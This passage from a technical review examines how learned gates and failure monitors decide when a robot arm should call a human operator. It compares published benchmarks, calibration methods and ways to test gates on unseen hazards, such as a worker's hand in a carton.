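4. It finds the most similar past situation in which a stored answer from the mentor was that same action. If even this one is too far away, it asks and stores the answer. Otherwise it acts.

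The learning in the first three steps keeps mistakes rare, and the distance check limits their size. Unlike an ordinary novelty score, the check does not count the arm's own uneventful runs as evidence that it can carry on. To continue past a gloved hand, the arm would need a similar scene in which the operator said to carry on. In Sirius-Fleet, by contrast, the robot's unsupervised runs help define what is familiar.

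Under these conditions, both regret and the share of steps on which the robot asks for help approach zero, but they can do so extremely slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on that share shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(4n+2)), where T is the number of steps. Halving the bound takes 64 times as many steps when n is 1 and about 4.4 trillion times as many when n is 10.

### How far a robot meets the conditions

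The 2025 follow-up improves these figures to 16 times and about 4.2 million times. It also brings the theory closer to robotics. The 2024 paper compares the agent with the mentor in the situations the agent reaches, so a robot arm that crushes a box may still score well if it handles the wreckage well. The follow-up compares the agent's whole run with a run the mentor would have made from the same start, so crushing the box counts against the arm.

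For this stricter comparison, the new algorithm's average loss of reward per step also approaches zero. Plaut and colleagues use what they call the "Heaven or Hell" problem to illustrate why the agent needs help. One of two untried actions leads to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward. The agent cannot work out which is which by reasoning, but a mentor can tell it.

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It requires a lot of computation, observation of everything relevant about the situation, and perfect measurements of distance, which they compare to having a perfect novelty detector. The packing arm meets none of these requirements. Its gate could mistake a gloved hand for a cardboard flap, and then the distance check would pass and the guarantee would no longer apply.

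The theory also assumes that a mentor answers every question before the agent acts, so the arm would have to stop in time and wait. The agent is guaranteed only to come close to the mentor's safety record, and the 2024 paper suggests that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application. An operator who sees the carton through one camera may not meet that standard. The agent in the follow-up begins with no knowledge, and the paper suggests that starting from stored data could greatly reduce the number of questions. A log of past takeovers could reduce questions about jams this way, but it still wouldn't contain an answer about hands.

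The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) keeps many candidate models of the world, each with a degree of belief, instead of measuring distance. It takes the most credible models until they cover a set share of its belief, called its pessimism, and then plans for the worst case among them. Suppose the agent gives three models 90%, 6% and 4% of its belief, and only the last predicts that the gripper will injure a hand. At 95% pessimism, the agent uses only the first two models and ignores the danger, but at 97% it includes the third and avoids the hand.

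The agent asks its mentor when it expects the mentor to do better than this cautious plan. Cohen and Hutter prove that an agent with enough pessimism will probably never cause an event that has never happened before. The designers don't have to name the event, so the result could cover an injury that nobody thought of, although the mentor might still cause it. The proof requires the true world to be among the candidates, and in general no computer can do the calculation. The packing arm would need at least one credible model in which hands can be hurt, and records of jams and drops give it no reason to form one.

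Liaw and Plaut's agent has no mentor, but it can still learn safely if some of the situations it meets are close to familiar ones. It acts only within a trusted region and stops acting wherever it has learned from past results that acting does harm. Its average loss per step then approaches zero for any fixed mix of situations, but the bound again worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions. The result also requires that doing nothing be safe. This is usually true for the packing arm, but not if the gripper has already pinned someone's hand.

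### What pretrained models could add

The argument about the two warehouses applies to a gate trained only on takeover records. Many recent robot policies start from models trained on huge collections of images and text, in which hands appear constantly, often alongside words about injury. Such a model might represent a hand in the carton as similar to a dangling sleeve that once led an operator to take over, and as unlike cardboard. The gate would then treat the hand as a reason to ask for help, based on the earlier takeover. This is the strongest reason to expect more from takeover records than the argument allows, though it depends on knowledge from the images and text that the records lack.

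*Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (Ruan, Dubois and Maddison, 2022) studies when a learned description of images carries over to new settings. It proves that no method is reliable without some knowledge of the new setting. For every new setting in which a learned description beats one that treats all images as identical, there are many in which it does worse. Training on images paired with captions can supply such knowledge, because a photograph and a sketch of the same object often have similar captions. The paper uses this to explain why CLIP, a model trained on 400 million such pairs, still performs well when the style of the images changes.

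Their result requires the captions to preserve whatever the task depends on. "A hand in a cardboard box" could describe both a hand beside a parked gripper and a hand two centimetres below a moving one, and the robot should ask for help only in the second case. The descriptions of new cases must also fall among those already labelled in the training data. If the records contain only jams and drops, a pretrained model may recognise the hand perfectly, but the gate will have no examples showing that a hand is a reason to ask for help. Ruan and colleagues tested their methods on image benchmarks in which the style changes but the categories stay the same, which is closer to a jam in a new corner of the carton than to a new hazard.

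Evidence for the reply would have to come from tests on robots. Researchers could remove every takeover for one kind of danger from the records, train the gate on the rest and then stage that danger with a dummy hand. To show that pretrained knowledge made the difference, they would need to run the same test on a gate without pretraining, with both gates set to make the same number of needless requests for help. The test should include harmless lookalikes, such as an empty glove in the carton or a hand beside a parked arm, because a gate that only reacts to unfamiliar objects would ask for help with those too. Researchers would also have to repeat the test with many kinds of danger, chosen before anyone sees the results, because even a hundred successful trials with hands would be little evidence that the gate can recognize a leaking battery.

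## How learned gates perform on unseen tasks and conditions

Several experiments partly test how a gate handles a danger withheld from its training data. Some move objects, change their shapes or make a game level harder, and others withhold entire tasks. Most of the gates and monitors learned from logged failures rather than takeovers, but the results still suggest how fast performance drops as conditions move away from the training data.

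### New objects, layouts and levels

In the TimelyDAgger tests, which moved or replaced objects, an expert kept correcting the robot and its threshold as it worked. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder problem. In its benchmark, YRC-Bench ("yield and request control"), a policy masters a task under easy conditions without access to an expert. Then the conditions change, an expert becomes available, and a gate has to decide at every step whether the policy or the expert acts. The gate can use the policy's internal workings but has no information about how the expert decides.

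The benchmark covers 19 environments in three domains:

- MiniGrid has three navigation puzzles. In one, the policy trains on a 5-by-5 grid with a locked door and moves to an 8-by-8 grid for the test.
- Procgen has 11 video games, with easy levels for training and hard ones for the test.
- CLIPort has five tabletop jobs for a simulated robot arm, such as packing boxes and stacking blocks. The test uses new shapes and colours.

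The score is the task reward minus a penalty for each step the expert takes. The penalty is α times the expert's average reward per step. For example, if the expert earns 10 points in 100 steps, or 0.1 per step, and α is 0.4, each step the expert takes lowers the score by 0.04 points, so handing over 30 steps lowers it by 1.2. Danesh and colleagues averaged the results over a range of α values because users differ in how much they mind being called.

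Setting a threshold is difficult when the gate can't be tested with the expert. Danesh and colleagues solved this by working entirely under the easy conditions, with a deliberately weak policy standing in for the struggling robot and the finished policy standing in for the expert. They then kept the threshold that scored best. For the packing arm, an engineer could train a second policy on 10 demonstrations instead of 100 and have the good policy take over when needed. This method requires a rough idea of how badly the real policy will do in the new conditions, since the weak policy has to be about as bad.

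The simplest gates always asked for help, never asked, or asked with 50% probability. Another asked at random with a tuned probability. Five gates used different measures of the policy's confidence in its next action. The last group used Deep SVDD, a novelty detector that learns to place familiar observations close to a central point and treats distant ones as new. As a stand-in for the best possible rule, the researchers trained a reference gate by reinforcement learning under the test conditions, with the expert present. A better rule could exist, so the gates may fall further short of the best possible rule than measured.

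No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and asking at random beat more sophisticated gates in several. The gates did worst on the robot arm, where even the weakest version of the reference beat every other gate on all five tasks. Its lead was 13.7% for packing pairs of objects into boxes (a score of 0.83 against 0.73) and 20.9% to 40.3% on the other four. The ordinary gates came close to the reference in only three environments, two of them grid puzzles.

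To find the cause, Danesh and colleagues tried choosing thresholds under the true test conditions instead of in rehearsal, which barely helped except in two games. Replacing the simple gates with ones trained by reinforcement learning helped substantially in 10 environments. The main limit was therefore that a single threshold on a confidence or novelty score can't express a good rule for asking. These results probably overstate how well the rehearsal works, because the researchers left out environments where it did not resemble the test closely enough, and it had worked poorly in many of those.

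The confidence measures beat the novelty detector in 10 of the 19 environments, but this comparison may be unreliable. In the paper's main text, the detector asks for help when its anomaly score is high, while in the appendix it asks when the score is low. If the appendix describes the actual program, the detector was asking for help in familiar situations.

A single score for reward and cost does not separate missed requests for help from needless ones, so it is hard to apply to a danger like the hand in the carton. One of the puzzles contains a deadly hazard, a strip of lava with a gap in it, and two of the gates came close to the reference on that puzzle. But the training version also contained lava, on a smaller grid.

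### New tasks

When a warehouse gives the packing arm a new job, such as filling bags, it has no records of takeovers for that job yet. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) studied whether one failure detector can work on tasks that were not in its training data. The robots ran vision-language-action models, which are meant to attempt new tasks without further training.

SAFE learns from complete runs, each labelled only as a success or a failure. At every step, it computes a failure score from the numbers in the policy's last layer. One version adds up the scores of the steps so far, and another uses a network with memory. In the main simulated tests, the detector was trained on seven household tasks and tested on three others.

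The results below are averages over four combinations of policy and simulator, except for STAC, which could run on only three. They give the percentage chance that a failed run gets a higher peak score than a successful one, so guessing would give 50.

| Method | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, adding up step scores | 81.4 | 78.0 |
| SAFE, with memory | 82.3 | 77.0 |
| Cosine distance from stored runs | 81.3 | 73.9 |
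| Mahalanobis distance from stored runs | 80.3 | 67.5 |
| STAC, disagreement between successive plans | 63.5 | 65.1 |

The distance methods were almost as good as SAFE on seen tasks. On unseen tasks they lost 7 to 13 points, while SAFE lost 3 to 5. A new task takes the robot into new situations whether or not it is failing, so distance from old data predicts failure less well. In the Sirius monitor's ablation, too, a trained failure classifier caught small errors that the novelty test missed.

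Gu and colleagues attribute the result to what they call a failure zone. When they plotted the internal features of the policy π0-FAST, failing runs from different tasks gathered in the same region. This may not hold for every policy, since Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) made a similar plot for OpenVLA in *ReAP* and found little separation between success and failure. SAFE's own scores fit this difference, with its adding-up version reaching 80.4 on unseen tasks with π0-FAST and 73.5 with OpenVLA.

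ReAP uses camera images and predicts the risk that a proposed action will create. Its main tests hold out runs rather than whole tasks, so they don't show how well it works on a new task. They confirm that the prediction depends on the action. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures that a monitor catches and the share of successful runs that it doesn't flag. It fell from 76.4% to 66.5% when they replaced the proposed actions with actions from another run of the same task.

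Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, improved on SAFE by changing how it learns from failed runs. SAFE treats every step of a failed run as failing, even if the robot did well until the last moment. Their method, Hide-and-Seek, asks only that the highest score in a failed run exceed the highest score in a successful run by a margin m. The penalty for a pair of runs is

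max(0, m − peak score in the failed run + peak score in the successful run).

When m is 1, peaks of 0.7 and 0.4 give a penalty of 0.7, which training reduces by pushing the peaks further apart. A second penalty uses the point where a failed run's score rises most sharply, and it trains the scores after that point to be higher, on average, than the scores before it.

The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent, first on seen and then on unseen tasks.

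| Test | Hide-and-Seek | SAFE, adding up scores | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks, OpenVLA (simulated) | 85.2 → 83.4 | 82.3 → 77.5 | 67.0 → 51.3 |
| Household tasks, π0 (simulated) | 88.5 → 89.2 | 87.0 → 80.1 | 78.8 → 63.4 |
| VLABench, π0.5 (simulated) | 85.6 → 71.3 | 78.8 → 64.1 | 63.7 → 61.1 |
| Cubes, π0.5 (real arm) | 96.6 → 91.4 | 99.2 → 79.7 | 68.3 → 68.1 |
| Kitchen items, π0.5 (real arm) | 96.8 → 97.2 | 78.4 → 87.8 | 77.9 → 63.0 |

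Hide-and-Seek's score barely fell in three of the tests but dropped 14 points on VLABench, to 71.3%. At that score, a monitor that raised false alarms in 20% of successful runs would miss about 37% of failures. Because results vary between tests, a good result on one set of new tasks is weak evidence of how a monitor will perform on the next.

Park and colleagues also tried a general-purpose vision-language model as the monitor, asking it at each step whether the robot had failed, which tests whether broad pretraining is enough. The model's balanced accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 84.3% for Hide-and-Seek, and each answer took 2.3 seconds instead of a thousandth of a second. The scoring was strict, because one mistaken answer anywhere in a successful run counted as a false alarm. Even so, a delay of over two seconds is too long when someone's hand is near a moving gripper.

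### Whether the warning comes in time

In the SAFE table, an alarm counts as a success even if it comes after a box has been crushed, because the measure uses the peak score of the whole run. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted an alarm only if it came no later than the failure. Gemini, an AI model, marked the moment of failure in each video as the first visible mistake or, if there was none, the point at which a human operator would take over.

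The VLA-TuG monitor reads a middle layer of the policy and trains only on what came before each failure. The largest test used 218 simulated tasks and withheld some of them from training in three ways. One version withheld 43 individual tasks. Another withheld 56 tasks with new combinations of familiar elements, such as a known skill with a different type of object. The hardest withheld every task for one of eight skills, so a monitor might be tested on button-pushing without training on it.

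The next table gives the average percentage of failures caught in time, over all thresholds that cause false alarms in at most 40% of successful runs. Flagging runs at random from the first step would score 20%.

| What the researchers withheld | VLA-TuG, seen → unseen | SAFE with memory, seen → unseen | Mahalanobis distance, seen → unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual tasks | 67.9 → 40.2 | 64.6 → 40.4 | 69.6 → 30.6 |
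| Combinations | 67.0 → 47.0 | 64.7 → 41.2 | 64.4 → 22.3 |
| A whole skill | 67.8 → 39.0 | 62.5 → 30.1 | 71.2 → 15.9 |
| One of eight tasks (real arm) | 47.6 → 25.8 | 44.5 → 25.1 | 43.0 → 19.6 |

The drops here are much larger than in the earlier tests. VLA-TuG lost between 20 and 29 points. On the real arm, it was barely better than guessing, and its small lead over SAFE disappeared when the researchers moved every failure time one second later. Part of the difference from the earlier tests comes from the tasks, but SAFE's drop was also far larger here than in its original study. A monitor may detect failures in a new task fairly well after they happen but still predict them poorly.

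The distance method scored highest of the three on familiar skills but did worse than guessing on new ones. An engineer who tested only on familiar skills would therefore have picked the method that performed worst on new ones.

### Error limits under shift

Podolinsky and colleagues also tried to guarantee VLA-TuG's error rates. Ordinary conformal calibration of such monitors limits false alarms but not misses. They set a target for each: at most a share α of successful runs may cause a false alarm, and the monitor must catch at least a share β of failures in time. The procedure, called Learn-then-Test, works as follows:

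1. Take a set of labelled runs that the monitor has not trained on.
2. For each of 181 possible thresholds, count the false alarms and the failures caught in time.
3. Calculate how likely results this good would be if the threshold in fact missed one of the targets.
4. Accept the threshold only if that is very unlikely. The calculation allows for the number of thresholds tried, so that all the accepted ones meet both targets with at least 90% confidence.
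5. If no threshold passes, report that the monitor can't meet the targets.

The last step lets an engineer learn before deployment that the gate isn't good enough. As with conformal calibration, the 90% confidence applies only to runs from the same source as the labelled ones. On unseen tasks, the researchers could therefore only measure how the gate performed. They repeated the procedure 14 times with different splits of the data.

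| Targets: false alarms / caught in time | Repeats with an accepted threshold | False alarms, seen → unseen | Caught in time, seen → unseen | False-alarm target met on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 15% / at least 15% | 7 of 14 | 5.3% → 9.8% | 39.2% → 27.1% | 6 of 7 |
| At most 20% / at least 35% | 7 of 14 | 10.4% → 15.5% | 58.1% → 37.0% | 5 of 7 |
| At most 30% / at least 45% | 7 of 14 | 15.2% → 24.5% | 68.2% → 50.6% | 6 of 7 |
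| At most 50% / at least 65% | 10 of 14 | 31.1% → 59.2% | 84.5% → 77.6% | 4 of 10 |

On seen tasks, every accepted threshold met the limits on both false alarms and misses. The abstract reports that the limits held on unseen tasks in up to 86% of repeats, against at most 21% for the baselines. The 86% comes from the table, where the false-alarm limit held in 6 of the 7 repeats with an accepted threshold. The limit on misses held in 5 of those 7. Both counts leave out another seven repeats in which no threshold was accepted.

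The baselines are two older rules for setting a threshold on the same monitor. The full results also show a smaller gap than the abstract does. With a target of 15% false alarms, one of the older rules succeeded in 29% of repeats, not 21%. With a target of 10%, the two older rules succeeded in 50% and 36% of repeats, and Learn-then-Test accepted no threshold.

Much of Learn-then-Test's advantage seems to come from its conservative thresholds. With a target of 15%, they gave a false-alarm rate of only 5.3% on seen tasks, which left room for the rate to rise on new ones. An engineer can get a similar effect by giving an older rule a stricter target. One older rule with a 10% target produced 15.6% false alarms on unseen tasks and caught 35.3% of failures in time, compared with 15.5% and 37.0% for Learn-then-Test with a 20% target. These averages cover different sets of repeats, but they suggest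 that Learn-then-Test mostly picks a safer threshold and does not make the monitor itself more reliable.

On unseen tasks, the limit on false alarms held more often than the limit on misses with the first three pairs of targets in the table. With the last pair, the limit on misses held in 9 of 10 repeats and the limit on false alarms in only 4. With the targets in the second row, the monitor did not catch 63% of failures on unseen tasks in time. A needless call wastes only a minute for the packing arm, so looser targets for false alarms may suit it better. But with the loosest targets, the monitor raised false alarms in 59% of successful runs on unseen tasks and still did not catch 22% of failures in time.

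Podolinsky and colleagues also use the two targets to work out how far an operator can trust an alarm. If a share π of runs fail, the chance that an alarm is genuine is at least

βπ / (βπ + α(1 − π)).

About 58% of the runs in the paper's main dataset failed, so with α at 0.20 and β at 0.35, at least 71% of alarms should be genuine. If the packing arm fails in only 1 run in 100, the same targets guarantee that less than 2% of alarms are genuine. Failures are common in all of these benchmarks because researchers choose difficult tasks. Someone supervising a robot that rarely fails would find the same monitor much less trustworthy.

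### What carries over to takeover records

SAFE, Hide-and-Seek and VLA-TuG all learned from runs in which nobody stopped the robot from failing. In takeover records, a person usually steps in before the robot fails, so the labels depend on that person's judgement. A gate trained on takeovers therefore learns from less reliable labels and will probably do no better on new tasks than these three monitors did.

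The idea of reading the policy's internal features should carry over, because an engineer can train the same small network on takeover labels. The results on labelling are useful too. Podolinsky and colleagues compared four ways of labelling a failed run, and the choice mattered most when they withheld a whole skill. On the same measure as before, the scores on the unseen skill were:

| Steps of a failed run labelled as failing | Score on an unseen skill |
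|---|---|
| Everything before the failure, with later steps left out | 39.0 |
| Only the last 2.4 seconds before the failure, with later steps left out | 25.5 |
| Every step, as in SAFE | 21.6 |
| The last 2.4 seconds and everything after the failure | 17.0 |

Takeover records have a small advantage here, because the operator usually steps in before the robot produces many steps of obvious failure. But the 2.4-second window, which did clearly worse than labelling everything before the failure, is close to the two-second pre-takeover window in Sirius. The two labelling methods performed almost the same when only individual tasks were withheld (39.9 against 40.2), so a test on mildly new tasks would not have revealed the problem.

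Labelling the whole stretch before a failure may work partly because it teaches the monitor which tasks tend to go wrong. The most common failure in the main dataset, at 37%, was acting on the wrong object, and a confusing scene may make that error predictable from the start. A packing arm with such a gate might call the operator as soon as a difficult carton came into view, before there was anything to correct.

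### A progress model that stays fixed

Reward-DAgger, the progress gate from Li and colleagues, avoids the problem of training a gate for each task. Its progress model, Robometer, scores how much of the task the robot has completed on a scale from 0 to 1. The gate learns nothing from takeovers. It applies two tests to these scores:

- Over the last 75 steps, progress has fallen almost without interruption and is at least 0.05 below its highest point. This catches a dropped item.
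- Over the last 225 steps, progress shows no upward trend. This catches a robot that keeps missing its grasp.

The trend is a rank correlation between progress and time, which is 1 if progress always rises and −1 if it always falls. The first test requires a value below −0.9 and the second a value below 0.

Li and colleagues tested whether gate settings chosen on some tasks work on others. When they tuned the gate on one simulated task and moved it to three others, balanced accuracy was an average of 5 percentage points lower than with settings tuned on the new task itself. When they tuned it on three tasks and moved it to a fourth, the average loss was zero, and calls for help came about 7% later at the same accuracy. They then fixed one setting, chosen on four tasks, and balanced accuracy changed by −1.3 and +0.4 percentage points on two further tasks.

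The real-arm experiments used the same setting without adjustment. Three of the four real tasks had exact or close matches in Robometer's training data, so only the fourth, taking a towel and a screwdriver out of a basket, was new to the progress model. On that task, the policy's success rate without help rose from 75% to 90% over two rounds of retraining, compared with 80% with ThriftyDAgger or Diff-DAgger. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one task with 20 runs per round.

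Unlike a gate trained on takeovers, this gate works from the first day of a new job, before anyone has taken over, and it doesn't need retraining when the policy changes. It also can't learn an operator's habit of stepping in late. But it lacks what operators know about dangers that don't show up as lost progress.

When a worker's hand enters the carton while the arm is lowering a box into place, estimated progress keeps rising, so neither test triggers a call for help. The estimate may not stall until the gripper has struck the hand. Even then, the first test can't operate until 75 steps have passed, and the second needs 225, which takes over 11 seconds at 20 steps a second. If a separate rule stopped the arm for hands, progress would stall and the gate would eventually call for help, but in response to the safe stop rather than the dangerous movement before it.

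The same applies to a box of glass that the arm packs too roughly or a leaking bottle that it places correctly. Li and colleagues did not test such dangers. A warehouse could run the progress gate alongside a gate trained on takeovers. The progress gate would cover stalls and drops in new jobs, but neither gate would have learned to stop for a hand.

### New kinds of danger

None of these experiments withholds a kind of danger from the training data and then tests the gate on it. Testing on a new task is weaker evidence, because the robot can fail at it in familiar ways. A monitor can transfer from boxes to mugs because a missed grasp looks much the same and counts as a failure with either object. This doesn't hold in the two warehouses with identical records, where nothing in the training data shows whether a hand near the gripper matters.

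SAFE, Hide-and-Seek and VLA-TuG define failure as not completing the task. If an arm struck someone's hand but still put the box in its place, the run would be labeled a success, and a monitor that stayed silent would be counted as correct. All three also have calibration methods that use successful runs to limit false alarms. If that run had a high score and was in the calibration set, it could raise the threshold and make the monitor less likely to call for help the next time.

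VLA-TuG's test on skills withheld from training comes closest to testing a monitor on an unfamiliar type of failure. VLA-TuG sorts failures into ten types, including wrong object, failed grasp and failed button press. Withholding the button-pushing skill probably removes most failed presses from the training data too, so the monitor must predict a type of failure that was rare in its training. But failed presses make up only 1.5% of the failures in that dataset, and the published score averages all eight skills, so it doesn't show how well the monitor predicts failed presses.

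Researchers could get a better answer from existing data. Podolinsky and colleagues have released 3,180 simulated runs with the type and time of each failure. In the largest group of tasks, about 136 failures involve the robot knocking over, pushing away or dropping an object. Researchers could remove all of these from the training data, keep the tasks the same, and measure how many the monitor catches in time. Nobody in these simulations can get hurt, so a good result would not show that the monitor can catch an injury to a worker's hand. A poor result would be a strong warning that it might miss one, because dropping an object is much more like the other failures than injuring a worker is.

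## Testing a gate and keeping it reliable in use

Suppose a safety manager is deciding whether to let the packing arm run unattended. The gate has done well on past takeovers, but nearly all were for jams and drops. The manager needs a test that covers other dangers, and a way to notice later if the gate gets worse.

### Leaving out whole kinds of hazard

Engineers often test a model on a random sample of the records. If they set aside a fifth of 400 jams, 320 go into training and 80 into the test, many from the same shifts and batches of cartons. A good result then shows only that the gate recognises more jams. To learn about unfamiliar dangers, the manager should have the records split by kind of hazard:

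1. List the kinds before training starts, using the takeover records but also the accident book, the maintenance log and the people who work beside the arm.
2. Pick one kind and remove every example of it from the data that trains the gate, sets its thresholds or fills its memory of normal scenes.
3. Train the gate, fix its thresholds, and only then test it on the missing kind.
4. Put that kind back, remove the next one, and repeat.
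5. Stage dangers that appear in no record, such as a dummy hand in the carton.

Thresholds belong in step 2 because a threshold tuned on examples of the missing kind already contains information about that kind. For their tests on new tasks, Park and colleagues set thresholds using only successful runs of familiar tasks.

Grouping the hazards takes judgement, so the manager should try both a narrow and a broad grouping. Removing only bare hands leaves gloves and sleeves in the records, while removing everything that involves people makes the test much harder. The worst result matters more than the average. It shows how well this way of building a gate handles a gap in the records, not how well the final gate will perform, because the final gate will train on all the records.

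The results will probably be worse than those from a random split. *FailBench* (2026) found current robot failure detectors unreliable outside the settings where their developers had tested them. Every detector fine-tuned for robot failures scored below all the general-purpose models except the smallest. Five of these detectors could be compared directly with the models they were fine-tuned from, and all five did worse. The manager should therefore also test the untuned model, in case training on takeovers has made the gate worse at everything else.

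### Counting missed and needless asks separately

A gate with a balanced accuracy of 90% could catch every danger but call for help in 20% of safe runs, or it could never call needlessly but miss 20% of dangers. Missing 20% might be acceptable for crumpled labels, but not for hands, so the manager needs the counts of missed dangers and needless calls for each kind of hazard.

Researchers often score detectors by whole runs. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a failed run counts as caught if the detector gives a warning at any step, and a single warning in a successful run counts as a false alarm. This avoids treating hundreds of nearly identical moments as separate tests, but, like the peak scores in the SAFE tests, it counts a failure as caught even if the warning comes too late.

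Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) showed in *EgoOddball* that a failure detector can score well just by counting steps. Their detector has no sensors and raises an alarm once a run has lasted longer than most or all of the successful runs used to calibrate it. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block, it had a balanced accuracy of 97.1%, compared with 71.2% for FIPER, a real failure monitor. Successful runs stopped when the robot finished, while every failed run continued to the limit of 38 steps, so an alarm for long runs caught all the failures.

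Run length alone could give a balanced accuracy of at least 76% in 21 of the 25 published sets of runs that Li and colleagues examined. They recommend comparing runs that are still going at the same step, where elapsed time alone can do no better than chance. In that comparison, FIPER did no better than chance on the block-pushing task at any of the points they tried, although it beat chance on some other tasks. A score that gives less credit for later alarms also helped, and elapsed time alone never significantly beat FIPER on that score.

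The packing arm's manager can run the same check. If normal cycles take 60 seconds and jammed ones take two minutes, a timer set to 61 seconds would catch every jam, but only after the box is crushed.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the gate calls for help in all 100 trials with a dummy hand. If its true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)^100. This chance falls to 5% when

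p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03.

The result therefore rules out miss rates above about 3% with 95% confidence. For larger numbers of trials, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of trials:

| Trials without a miss | Miss rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single miss in 100 trials raises the limit to 4.7%. The manager can't drop that trial and start again, because repeating a test until it has no misses makes the calculation meaningless.

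Independent trials are hard to achieve. A hundred trials with the same glove, in the same carton, on the same afternoon provide little more information than a few would. Testers should vary the hand, the sleeve, the angle, the lighting and the stage of packing.

When testing a gate on new kinds of danger, the number of kinds matters more than the number of trials. If the manager leaves ten kinds out of training and the gate handles all ten, it could still fail on about a quarter of other kinds, even if future dangers come from the same source as those ten, which nobody can promise. In the real-robot tests by Park and colleagues, each split had one unseen task with 40 runs, which is enough to compare detectors but gives little evidence of how they would handle the range of tasks a warehouse might add.

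False alarms need a similar calculation. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 sounds low, but a gate that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If the errors are independent, that gives

36,000 × 0.001 = 36 alarms an hour,

or one every 100 seconds. Twenty arms would produce 720. Limiting one arm to a single false alarm per eight-hour shift would take an error rate of 1 in 288,000.

Requiring two alarms in a row would cut the rate to about one false alarm every 28 hours only if errors were independent. Consecutive images are nearly the same, so a shiny carton that causes one false alarm will probably cause another a tenth of a second later. For the same reason, 36 false checks may come in three bursts of twelve, which the operator would experience as three calls. The manager should therefore count calls per hour over several days of ordinary work instead of calculating them from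 an error rate per step.

### Whether help arrives in time

A call is useful only if the operator can respond and fix the problem before it is too late. In the run with the caught box, a call at second 36 comes two seconds before the cardboard buckles, so an operator who needs three seconds is too late unless the arm stops when it calls.

Researchers don't always measure how early an alarm comes from the right moment. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) reports alarms 17 to 34 chunks of actions before a failed run timed out, but a run can become impossible to recover long before it times out. The manager should have someone mark the last moment when help would have worked, and count any later call for help as a missed ask.

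Testers should measure the operator's response time during ordinary shifts. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people responded to a well-timed warning about a road hazard in 0.28 seconds on average when every trial contained a hazard. In another experiment, where only half the trials contained one, the average was 1.67 seconds. Other differences between the experiments may explain part of the gap, but an operator who knows that every call in a test is real will probably respond faster than one working during a quiet night. In the 20-person trial with the exploring robot, participants told Jiang and colleagues that alerts helped most when they were focused on the other task, so the test should give operators other work to do.

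The test should also include calls that nobody answers. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told a US senator that if nobody responds to a truck's request, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. The packing arm's equivalent is to hold still, provided it isn't pressing on anything.

Even a timely call for help may not improve the outcome. This is hard to judge from takeover records because they don't show what would have happened without the takeover. Li and colleagues argue that showing a benefit takes a separate, controlled study of how people respond to calls, including their errors and delays. If the boxes are cheap, the warehouse could answer a random half of the calls about jams and compare the damage with and without help. For calls about people's hands, the test has to use a dummy because an unanswered call could lead to an injury.

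### What the records miss once the robot decides

While a person watches the arm, the takeover records can include any problem they notice. Once the gate decides when to call, people see mainly the cases it flags. The records then show how often the gate calls needlessly but include few of its misses, so a fall in takeovers doesn't necessarily mean the arm has improved. As with the Sirius monitor, retraining makes this worse if every unflagged moment counts as normal.

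More records of a robot's calls for help can't show how many dangerous moments it missed. In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) study filters that choose which items people will review, such as a search that selects documents for lawyers. They prove that labels from the selected items alone can't put any useful limit on how many relevant items the filter missed. Suppose a robot arm packs 5,000 boxes a day and asks for help with about 100 of them. The records of those 100 calls would look the same whether the other 4,900 boxes included no dangerous moments or fifty.

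Somebody therefore has to check some of the 4,900, and the number depends on how many misses the warehouse wants to rule out. If every check comes back clean and the reviewers make no mistakes, these are the approximate numbers for 95% confidence:

| To rule out this many misses or more | Unflagged boxes to check, of 4,900 |
|---|---|
| 49 | 290 |
| 5 | 2,200 |
| 1 | 4,655 |

Companies that already run fleets may check the wrong cases to tell whether a gate works. Tesla told the senator that team leads randomly audit help requests to see whether remote operators acted correctly, and that it also reviews data on crashes and other incidents. Auditing requests can reveal when an operator responded wrongly, but not when a car should have asked for help and didn't.

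### Looking for missed asks

Random checks can also adjust the gate. In Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, an expert reviews every decision whose confidence score is below a threshold τ, and each of the others with a small probability γ. When a review finds an error, the program changes the threshold:

τ_new = τ + η(1 − π − α)/π.

Here π is the probability that the case is reviewed, which is 1 below the threshold and γ above it. The number α is the share of errors the user is willing to let through, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 0.1, γ at 0.02 and η at 0.01, an error found by a random check raises the threshold by 0.44, while an error in a case already due for review lowers it by 0.001. The random check has a much larger effect because, at a rate of 1 in 50, each error it finds represents about 50 that nobody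 saw.

Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of errors that escape review differs from α by at most (1/η + 1/γ)/n, where n is the expected number of errors. In this example the limit is 150/n, which is one percentage point with 15,000 expected errors. With 15 it is 1,000 percentage points, which is too large to rule anything out. They acknowledge that the guarantee is weak when errors are rare and offer a different error measure for those cases. The proof also assumes that the expert corrects each error under review. A warehouse would have to review most of the arm's movements on video afterwards, too late to prevent an injury.

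Checking a random 2% of 5,000 boxes a day means watching 100 clips daily. If the gate misses a hand once in 50 days, these checks will catch one of those misses about once in seven years. Random checks are therefore good for finding common mistakes, such as a type of jam the gate routinely misses, but almost useless for finding rare dangers.

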